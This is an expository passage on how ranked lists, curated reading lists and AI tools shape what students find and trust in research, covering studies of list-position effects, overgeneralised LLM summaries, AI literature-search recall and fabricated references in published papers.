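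The method is good but not perfect, because an author who submitted 40 minutes after the deadline may still have hoped for a high place, especially on a quiet day. The problem is worse for the particle physics papers, where an author who submitted after 21 minutes counted as indifferent.

To explain the effect on downloads, Haque and Ginsparg propose that a reader may get distracted at each entry, perhaps by opening a paper, and not come back to the list. If the chance of this were 10% per entry, 39% of readers would reach the tenth paper and 5% would reach the thirtieth. But a year later, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) reported that in the two particle physics fields, papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, almost as many as those near the beginning, perhaps because some readers start from the bottom. In the eye-tracking replication, people shown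 the reversed list also looked most at the top and bottom, but the bottom of that list held Google's best results.

### The NBER's weekly email

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, sends economists a weekly email listing its new working papers. Feenberg and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that papers listed first were about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. The order was effectively random, so on average the first papers should have been no better than the others. The result is therefore easier to interpret than the arXiv one, where the researchers had to infer each author's intentions from the submission time.

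Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation is that economists with little time look only at the first few papers. These readers could have judged any paper on the list, but only after opening it. Knowing how the list was ordered may not help much either. The arXiv authors who hurried to submit at 4 p.m. plainly knew that position depended on timing, and many of them presumably read the same list.

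Experts have some protection that a newcomer lacks. An economist who skips the eighth paper in an email may hear about it at a conference or from a colleague, and will recognise why it matters, whereas the student has no source other than her list.

### Online access and narrower citation

Search tools might also influence what researchers cite in ways other than the order of results. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans combined a database of 34 million articles with records of when journal issues became available online. As more issues came online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that people who leafed through printed volumes came across work they were not looking for, while search engines and links take readers quickly to what others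 already consider important.

Other researchers disputed this. *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2009) found that citations were becoming more spread out. A growing share of papers received at least one citation, and it took a growing share to account for half of all citations. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak and colleagues, 2014), written by people who worked on Google Scholar, found that the share of citations going to articles at least ten years old had grown since 1990, reaching 36% in 2013.

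Evans and his critics could both be partly right, because he estimated the effect of online access while they described the overall trend. Online access might have narrowed researchers' citations while other changes, such as longer reference lists, spread them more widely. But the critics' findings make it hard to claim that science as a whole narrowed its reading in those years. Evans's evidence is also less direct than the evidence from arXiv and the NBER. He compared citations as more issues came online, which avoids judging the quality of individual papers, but journals did not go online at random and many other things about research changed at the same time.

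### Lists made by a named person

Before search engines, a student would probably have started with a list somebody had chosen, such as a course syllabus or a textbook's recommended reading. These lists direct attention too. Haque and Ginsparg describe a study by Phillips and colleagues (1991), who found that journal articles received more citations after a newspaper had covered them. During a strike, the newspaper prepared stories that it never distributed, and the articles covered in those stories did not get the same boost. The extra citations therefore seem to have come from the publicity and not from journalists choosing better articles.

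A list made by a person can have low recall, and its reader cannot calculate the recall any more than she could for a tool's list. Unlike with a tool's list, though, she can often guess what kind of paper is missing. A syllabus usually gives the professor's name, the date and the course title. One dated 2019 contains nothing newer. If the professor has spent her career defending one side of a dispute, her syllabus may under-represent the other side and include too many of her own papers. A journal's editors' picks usually come from that journal, which has an interest in promoting its own papers. Goldman's evidence about experts, such as their interests and credentials, is therefore useful even to a reader who cannot judge the papers.

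The student can also ask the professor why a paper is missing. The professor may have read it and thought it weak or too difficult for the course, or may never have heard of it. With an unexplained ranking, the student cannot tell whether the system rated a missing paper badly, never had access to it, or ranked it just below the cutoff. If an LLM produced the list, she can ask for its reasons and will probably get some, but the LLM may compose them on the spot, and they may not describe how it chose the papers.

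A simple, stated rule gives her some of the same help. If a database sorts papers by citations, she can expect recent papers to be near the bottom and look there, or re-sort by date. A named curator is more useful when importance is a matter of judgement, since no simple rule would pick out the paper that overturned half of the others. But curators copy from each other, and professors who trained in the same department may share the same gaps, so several similar syllabuses are weaker evidence of a complete list than they appear.

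## AI summaries and the errors that survive reading

A student with twenty papers may ask an LLM to summarise them instead of reading them all. What she knows about each paper then depends on a few sentences the LLM wrote. She may notice some mistakes because they seem odd, but others look just like correct statements, and she can find those only by opening the paper.

### What a reader needs in order to notice an error

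| Error | Example | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The summary mentions a placebo group that the trial did not have | Sometimes general knowledge, otherwise the paper |
| Claim tied to the wrong source | The summary credits a real finding to a paper that does not contain it | The paper it names |
| Conclusion broader than the study | A result from one hospital becomes a result about patients in general | The paper's account of whom it studied and for how long |
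| Changed tone | "A small improvement" becomes "a promising improvement" | The paper's own wording |
| Omitted caveat | The summary leaves out that a third of the participants dropped out | The whole paper, since nothing in the summary points to the gap |

An invented fact is sometimes easy to notice because it may contradict something the reader knows or another part of the summary. An omitted caveat is the hardest error to notice, because a reader could check every sentence of the summary against the paper, find each one correct, and still not learn that a third of the participants dropped out.

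A single sentence can contain several of these errors. Take this invented abstract:

> We tested a recorded breathing exercise on people with mild insomnia. Listening to it every night for six weeks reduced symptoms in 40 adults by an average of three points on a 28-point scale. The study had no control group.

An LLM might summarise it as "A nightly breathing exercise reduces symptoms of insomnia and is an effective option for people who sleep badly."

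The summary changes the abstract's "reduced symptoms in 40 adults over six weeks" to "reduces symptoms", which turns a result for 40 people into a general claim about the exercise. It also omits the word "mild", the six weeks and the size of the improvement. The phrase "an effective option" is close to medical advice, but the study had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the participants would have slept better after six weeks anyway.

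Reading the summary more carefully would not help, because the sentence "A nightly breathing exercise reduces symptoms of insomnia" could also summarize a trial with 4,000 people, a control group and five years of follow-up. An expert would know to ask how many people took part, but she too would have to open the paper to find out.

### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often LLMs broaden conclusions in this way. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity (such as "parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

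Of the 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one, after a simple request for a summary and after a request that also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
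| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, with Claude as the exception. Across the whole study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. A student who asks for accuracy may trust the summary more, although with most of the models she has reason to trust it less.

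Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but many chat interfaces don't let users change the setting.

The paper concludes that Claude models did not share the tendency to overgeneralise. This seems too strong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries had broad conclusions in 40 cases, twice as many as the abstracts. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), which is weak evidence of no difference.

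Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. With the simple request, the number of broad conclusions rose from 51 for LLaMA 2 to 89 for LLaMA 3.3, and from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 and 40 for its successors. In the GPT series it rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident and widely applicable ones. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current systems, but there is little reason, given the trend, to assume that newer models fix the problem by themselves.

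People also overgeneralise, so the researchers compared three of the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85). If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, this ratio would imply that about 68% of the LLM summaries did, which is just over twice as many, not five times. The experts were also a demanding comparison, since a university press office might have done much worse.

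The figures count harmless changes along with serious ones. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", which would mislead few readers. A more serious change involved a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial found that either of two doses, given weekly, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with or without certain other treatments. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. A doctor who read only that sentence would not know the doses or how briefly the researchers followed the patients.

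### AI answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, looked for a wider range of errors in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study based on earlier work by the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

The EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. It found that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 81% of the answers had at least one problem when minor ones are included.

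Gemini accounts for much of this. The report by the EBU and BBC found significant issues of some kind in 76% of Gemini's answers. It found significant sourcing issues in 72% of them, compared with fewer than 25% of each other assistant's answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three still averaged about 35% for significant issues of any kind and about 17% for sourcing.

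The assistants may have been improving. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of answers had significant issues, and ASIS International compares that with a later figure of 37%. The later figure can cover only some of the answers in the EBU study, since the rate for all of them was 45%.

The professional journalists who took part in the assessment were better placed than most readers to spot a misattributed claim, but they worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Ratings from evaluators with no stake in the result would be more convincing, although the journalists' interest in it doesn't make their ratings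 wrong.

### Changes of tone and decisions to buy

A summary can get every fact right and still leave the reader with a better or worse impression than the original would. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise product reviews and media interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average.

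UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* covers GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models, most of them small. None was a leading model when the paper came out, so the rate may differ for the assistants most people use.

Some of the apparent changes may also be labelling mistakes. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini agreed with customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If the model mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if no summary changed the tone. The real share is probably lower, because a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

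The researchers tested whether a changed tone affects decisions by asking 70 people to read either original reviews or LLM summaries of them, for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes the summary readers about 60% more likely to say they would buy, not 32% as UC San Diego's description has it.

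However, the participants saw atypical summaries. According to the reply to reviewers, these had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In an earlier version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues tested four models and reported that only about 4% of the product summaries made this change. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6 to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. Those summaries would presumably have made people less willing to buy.

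If 4% of summaries raise the chance of a purchase by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average increase is just over one point. The experiment is good evidence that readers act on a change of tone they cannot see, but it does not show that AI summaries generally make people buy more. One reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use LLMs at a scale human summarisers could not feasibly match, so what matters is whether the bias is acceptable. That is a fair point about deployment, but it leaves open whether shoppers would be better off with human summaries.

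People made some of the same errors when they summarised this study. The paper's abstract gives the 32% figure but omits how the researchers chose the summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but the paper's figure is for questions about news from after the models' training.

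Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favoured the beginning of a text. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was more similar to the first third of the original than to the middle third, by more than a set margin. Research papers often discuss their limitations near the end, so summaries of research with the same tendency could omit caveats. But the study tested only reviews and interviews, and one of the paper's reviewers considered the margin arbitrary.

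### What people learn from a summary

Even a summary without errors may teach readers less than finding the sources themselves would. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They randomly assigned people to research topics, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, with either an LLM or a traditional web search (Science News, *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s superficial*).

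People who used the LLM reported shallower knowledge than people who searched, even when the core facts were the same and the summaries came with live web links. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who search have to find and combine sources themselves, while an LLM does this for its users.

People can misjudge how much they have learned, so the advice participants wrote afterwards is better evidence. infoDOCKET (2025), a library news site, reports that 1,501 evaluators rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice written after LLM searches less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

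The evaluators judged how good the advice seemed, not whether it was right. Their ratings also don't show that someone who learned from an LLM would be worse at noticing a mistake in the next summary she reads. That seems likely, since she will have seen fewer sources to compare that summary with, although web searches can mislead people too.

An LLM answer doesn't have to replace wider reading. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's browsing outside the laboratory and found that LLM use was associated with more exploration by individuals and with a shift in how people divide their attention across the web. This association may partly reflect the kind of people who choose to use LLMs.

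### Whether links support the answer, and whether people open them

Many assistants now attach links to their answers. A link helps a reader check a sentence only if the linked page contains the evidence and she opens it.

To measure support, evaluators can split an answer into separate statements and check whether the page cited for each one supports it. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that have a supporting citation, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. If an answer makes ten statements and cites one page for each of eight of them, and six of those pages support their statements, its citation precision is 75% (six of eight) and its citation recall is 60% (six of ten).

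The EBU's 31%, by contrast, is the share of whole answers with a serious sourcing problem. An answer with nine good links and one badly misleading one could count as a failure, and so could an answer with no sources. The 31% therefore doesn't measure what share of individual links a reader could rely on.

The result also depends on how strictly the evaluators judge support. Suppose an assistant writes that a breathing exercise reduces symptoms of insomnia and links to the invented trial. A lenient evaluator would accept the link because the trial did report fewer symptoms, but a strict one would reject it because the trial covered only 40 adults for six weeks and had no control group. An answer can therefore score well on both measures and still overgeneralise. Neither measure detects an omitted caveat, because there is no statement to check, and a mistaken page can fully support a false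 statement.

People often don't open the links, as in the search experiment that Kim and colleagues cite. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, almost a third of participants opened no ordinary web pages. Neither experiment can show how often people open links in everyday use, when they are busier and nobody is recording them.

A reader who does open the link may need to read past the abstract. The abstract would be enough for the breathing exercise, and publishers usually make abstracts free even when the article is paywalled. But 88 of the 100 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee took from general science journals already had a broad conclusion by their criteria. If such a conclusion goes further than the evidence, a faithful summary will repeat the exaggeration, and the reader will have to check the methods and results to discover it.

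## AI literature reviews and reference lists

A literature review describes what researchers have found about a question, where they disagree and what nobody has studied yet. Newcomers often read one first so they don't have to find and read all the papers themselves. People increasingly seem to use AI to write reviews. In *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, Smyth and Cunningham (2025) counted words that LLMs overuse, such as "delve", in abstracts from 2024 and found a stronger sign of AI use in reviews than in other papers.

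The student could also ask an AI tool to write a review just for her. Like a reading list, the review might leave out the paper that overturned half of the others, but it would also include a conclusion drawn from the remaining papers.

### From a question to a finished review

A tool that searches for papers goes through roughly seven steps to produce a review:

| Step | Example of a mistake | Whether the finished review shows it |
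|---|---|---|
| Turning the question into search terms | The tool searches for "insomnia" but not "sleep disturbance" | Only if the review lists its search terms |
| Retrieving papers | A paywall or a blocked website keeps the tool from reading a paper | No |
| Ranking them | An important paper comes 60th, and the tool reads only the first 50 | No |
| Selecting some | The tool discards a relevant paper | No |
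| Extracting findings | The tool copies a wrong number or leaves out a caveat | Only if the reader opens the paper |
| Synthesising them | The review claims that researchers agree when they don't | Sometimes, to a reader who knows the field |
| Citing sources | A reference does not exist, or does not support the sentence | Yes, if the reader looks it up |

A reader can check only what is in the review. She has some chance of catching mistakes in the last three steps, because she can compare the resulting sentences and references with the papers. Mistakes in the first four steps mostly cause papers to be left out, and a review with missing papers can read just as well as a complete one.

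Losses in the early steps of an AI literature review compound. Suppose the search terms match 80% of the relevant papers, the tool can open 70% of those, and it selects 80% of the ones it opens. The review will draw on about 45% of the relevant papers, even though no single step lost more than 30%. The tool can recover some of the missing papers by searching again with different terms or following the references in the papers it has found.

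### Answering from memory or from a search

An LLM without a search tool writes references the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely words. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can combine real authors' names, a plausible title and a prestigious journal or conference into a reference to a work that does not exist. The model will often get a famous paper right because its training text mentioned the paper many times, but that text contains much less about obscure papers.

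An AI tool that searches for papers starts from records of real ones, so it is less likely to invent references. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found no invented references in the five searches they scored for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, though two of the search reports attached wrong titles to real articles.

An AI assistant that searches the web may still give references that don't support the sentences they follow. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical answers in which the sources given by GPT-4o with web search didn't support about 30% of its statements. An assistant that can search may also answer from memory, and the resulting reference list can look the same as one from a search.

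### A search for 102 known articles

To measure recall, Al Kalbani and colleagues used a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. The review's authors had searched several databases for the exact phrase and found 102 articles. In July and August 2026, five AI tools received the same instructions to find articles containing it:

| Tool | Articles found, out of 102 |
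|---|---|
| Codex | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 |
| All five together | 57 |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16 of them, so nobody could check the other 19.

A reader could do without many of the missing articles, because 84 of the 102 mention the Spanish plume only in passing. The other 18 discuss it in some depth, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of them. Even the best tool missed a third of the articles a newcomer would most want to read.

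Much of the problem was that the tools lacked access to articles. Codex and Claude Code, which run on the user's own computer, repeated the search after a researcher had logged in to a university library. Codex then found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The login opened subscription journals and also got the tools past some websites that had blocked them, so the test does not show how much each effect contributed.

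The tools could also fail to access free articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and without the login Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles. Another journal, *Weather*, has only scanned images of its articles from before about 2005, and a search cannot match the text in them. The five tools together found 2 of the 11 articles from those years. The number of results also depends on the database. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

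These barriers affect older work more. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A student might conclude that few people studied the subject before 2020, when the tool just could not read their work. Someone without a library login gets a less complete review and can open fewer papers to check it.

The test covered one topic, and each tool ran once. It also involved searching for an exact phrase, which makes access to full texts unusually important. The choice of search terms might matter more for a question that people describe in many different words. The tools used recent models, but these may have learned about the original review during training, which would have made the task easier.

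### Different lists from the same question

An AI search tool may give a different list of papers each time. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) compared four widely available tools with a librarian's search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Each run could return up to 20 papers, and Kudelka checked whether the references were accurate and whether the results of repeated runs matched.

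Requests in everyday language often produced too few papers, faulty references and little overlap with the librarian's list. Boolean queries, which join exact terms with words such as AND and OR, gave more complete runs and more references that the librarian could trace. But the lists still changed from run to run, so a list can depend partly on chance even if every paper on it is real and relevant.

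A student who asks only once will not notice that the list changes between runs. If two runs each give her 20 good papers but share only ten, either list would look carefully chosen on its own. The audit covered only 16 runs, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is for any one tool. Its results are also a reason to be cautious about small differences in the Spanish plume test, such as Codex's 42 articles and ChatGPT's 40.

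How much the instability matters depends on the purpose. In *Better AI Search Rubrics*, Tay argues that people who write systematic reviews need to know exactly what was searched and whether others can repeat the search. This may matter much less to an undergraduate writing an essay on a familiar topic. The student mainly needs a few credible sources, which several different lists could provide.

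### Elicit and automated screening

Elicit, a research tool, searches the Semantic Scholar database and uses LLMs to screen and summarise papers. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* tested whether Elicit would find the studies that researchers had included in four systematic reviews about glaucoma. Elicit found 15 of 30, 2 of 32, 6 of 14 and 3 of 30, or about a quarter overall.

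Elicit's precision was better than its recall would suggest. Its search for the first review returned 270 results, and 15 of them, or about one in 18, were among the included studies. Conventional searches for systematic reviews are very broad, and *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* found that their median precision was 0.83%, or about one relevant study in 120 results. This comparison is only rough because the topics differ.

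The comparison also somewhat understates Elicit's performance. If the studies in a published review define the right answer, the original search cannot miss any, and a relevant study that only Elicit finds counts as a mistake. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* reports that in all four of its cases, Elicit found studies that the original reviews had not included. The paper recommends Elicit for preliminary searches, but not yet as a replacement for conventional ones.

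Automation has had more success with screening, in which reviewers discard irrelevant papers based on their titles and abstracts. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of research on updating medical guidelines, describes a program that screened papers about neck pain. Given one relevant and one irrelevant paper chosen at random, the program would rank the relevant one higher about 92% of the time. A team can use such a ranking to read the most promising papers first, and can screen a sample by hand to estimate how many relevant papers the program misses. Someone who asks a chatbot for a finished review cannot easily make that estimate.

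The same review concludes that LLMs can write search queries but are not yet reliable enough to retrieve or screen papers on their own for systematic reviews. Some developers claim much more. Smyth and Cunningham mention a group that says it took two days to reproduce 12 reviews by Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical reviews, a task that would normally take about 12 years of work. Smyth and Cunningham consider the quality of such fast reviews open to question.

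Specialised systems may also perform differently from general-purpose assistants. Al Kalbani and colleagues did not test any specialised systems, such as OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues built to answer scientific questions from papers it retrieves.

### Selection and synthesis

Selecting different papers from the same pool can change a review's message. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, started with 280 papers about how food systems change. An LLM wrote one review from papers it had selected and another, with the same prompt, from papers the researchers had selected. The first review was mainstream and politically neutral, while the second was critical and paid more attention to power, although nobody had asked for either approach.

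Only 20% of the papers appeared in both the LLM's selection and the researchers'. This doesn't show that the LLM chose badly, because the researchers had views of their own, had included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, and judged the differences themselves. But a student who received one version would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible. Lahlou and colleagues call this the "bias of ignorance", since people don't know what they didn't get. They also note the paradox that better prompts can correct most of the problems they found, but only if users know the field well enough to notice them, which takes the reading that AI was supposed to save.

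Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools all 102 articles and asked for a database describing each one. The tools recognised all 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the articles that mention it only in passing in the same group. A student would think far more people had studied the subject closely than really had.

Two of the tools copied every quotation word for word, and the third changed the wording in 7 of 101. Accurate quotations are reassuring because a reader can check them, but they are weak evidence that the tool correctly identified an article's purpose.

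Two experts then rated reviews written by the same tools, without knowing which tool had written each one. Both gave every review a higher score for accuracy than for insight, partly because the instructions focused on preventing errors and never asked for interpretation. The instructions also told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, yet one review claimed "absolute consensus". This resembles the overgeneralised summaries of single papers, except that a reader cannot discover the error by checking any one paper.

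A review described the plume as warm and moist, as several of its sources do, but the scientists who first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had repeated an error already in the literature, so even a reader who carefully checked the sources would have missed it without knowing the original definition.

### Fabricated references from LLMs

A fabricated reference is one of the easier mistakes to detect, because the work either exists or doesn't. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search access for papers on about 100 topics in AI, biomedicine, climate science and structural engineering. The models produced 69,557 references, including repeats. A program looked up each one in three databases and scored how well its title, authors and year matched a real paper.

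About 42% of the references fell below the score Naser required to count them as real. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among topics, it was lowest for AI (26.6%) and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), whose papers are more often paywalled and so probably appear less in training data.

Many of these failures were probably references to real papers with some details wrong. About 58% of the failures narrowly missed the required score, and when another model searched the web for 75 of these, it classified 71 as genuine. Counting all the near misses as real cuts the overall failure rate from 42% to 17%, with individual models ranging from 9.3% to 23.8%. Only 6% of the failures had no detectable resemblance to any paper in the databases. The difference between a garbled reference and an invented one matters to a student because she can usually still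 find the paper from a garbled reference.

The failure rate varied widely with the prompt. Requests for recent papers failed 74.1% of the time, and requests for the most influential ones failed 55.0% of the time. Both figures are above the overall rate, presumably because the total also includes prompts that supplied a list of papers to choose from. The instructions for answering from memory told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, so a model confident of only five could not follow both instructions.

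Naser concludes that models fabricate references only when asked for them, because none appeared in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows that the models can follow that instruction, not what they would do without it.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini failed far less often than GPT-4o-mini (11.4% compared with 45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than Haiku 3.5 (56.8% compared with 48.8%). Naser did not test leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading assistant with a search tool would fail.

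### Agreement between models as a filter

Naser found that references were much more likely to be real if several models gave the same one. Among titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that three or more named. When Naser asked one model the same question three times, 28.6% of the titles that appeared once were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

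Agreement between models seemed much less useful on the multiple-choice questions described earlier, where models that were wrong often chose the same wrong option. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models can easily make the same mistake. They will seldom invent the same title, because there are so many possible titles.

The improvement from 16.5% to 95.6% overstates the gain from filtering, because the lower figure covers only the titles that no second model gave. About 58% of all the references counted as real before any filtering, so a better estimate of the gain is from roughly 58% to 96%. Even this may be too high, because Naser does not say whether the comparison left out the prompts with a supplied list, and models that copy from the same list will agree on real papers.

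The filter improves precision but lowers recall, because it also discards real papers that only one or two models name. Even without the filter, the models tended to cite famous work. Depending on the model, the real papers they cited had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, while the typical median in these fields is 50 to 100. Keeping only papers that three models name probably strengthens this tendency, and might well remove a recent paper that few people have cited yet. For a list of 20, the student would do better to search for each title, which takes a few seconds and directly tests whether the paper exists.

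### Fabricated references in published papers

People can remove fabricated references before publishing. To see how many remain, Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues. A program flagged 2,530 references that it could not match, and a team of 16 people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed that 739 references in 604 papers were invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

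About 70% of the flagged references turned out to be acceptable. An automated check can therefore narrow the search, but many authors would face unfair accusations if nobody reviewed its results.

Checking the whole literature by hand is impractical, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of fabricated references without deciding which ones were fabricated. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints (papers posted before journal publication) from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The rest were journal articles from PubMed Central. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they hadn't found.

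Some references to real works have no match because a program misread the title or the databases don't include the work. Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happened before LLMs came into wide use, and attributed only the later increase to fabrication. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before LLMs and 1.4% have none now. Among a million new references, 14,000 would have no match, but the earlier rate would account for about 10,000 of them. The estimate would be 4,000 fabricated references, with no way to tell which of the 14,000 they are.

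By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references in bioRxiv were fabricated, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their data stopped in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued through December.

Most of the increase in unmatched references came from papers with only a few of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who confirms that two or three references exist has therefore learned little about the rest.

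### What the estimate can and cannot establish

The timing of the increase suggests that LLMs caused it, as do the higher rates in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields). But the method would also count anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. For example, if authors had begun to cite more works that the databases don't cover, those references would look fabricated.

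Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound. They looked only for titles that don't exist, so they missed citations of real papers that don't support the claims attached to them, which they believe are more common. They also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference may go uncounted once other papers copy it. But their method, which allowed for small differences in titles, would count a badly garbled title of a real paper as fabricated, and Naser's results suggest that LLMs produce many of those.

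The estimate applies to large groups of papers and cannot show that a particular author used an LLM or meant to deceive anyone. A fabricated reference also does not prove that the sentence citing it is false.

Last authors whose papers had fabricated references had published fewer papers by 2022 than last authors of similar papers: 62% fewer in arXiv, 63% in bioRxiv, 73% in SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Less experienced authors may use LLMs more. They also know fewer of the real papers, so they are less likely to notice that a cited one doesn't exist. The comparison doesn't show which explanation matters more, or that most inexperienced authors cite fabricated references.

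Journals seem to remove few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and report that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Some of the unmatched references may have been real but obscure works, which journals had no reason to remove. If the calculation did not fully allow for this, the true percentage could be lower. The comparison also excludes preprints that journals rejected, some of which may have had the worst reference lists.

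Incorrect references get published partly because peer reviewers seldom check them thoroughly. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries unchecked. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), reviewers said the criteria they had to follow did not mention citation accuracy. Readers may assume that reviewers have checked the references, when the reviewers assumed the authors had done so.

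### How researchers decide what to trust

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), Gautam, Choi and colleagues asked 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to think aloud as they explored a topic with AI tools in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The tools included Elicit and Research Rabbit, which finds papers by following citations.

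All 15 fell back on signs of credibility that did not depend on the tool. They were more likely to trust a paper if they knew and respected its author's earlier work. If they didn't know the author, they considered the paper's methods, number of citations, relevance to their topic, and journal or conference. The researchers interviewed for *HiPaper* (2026) likewise preferred to choose papers themselves by title, venue, keywords and citations.

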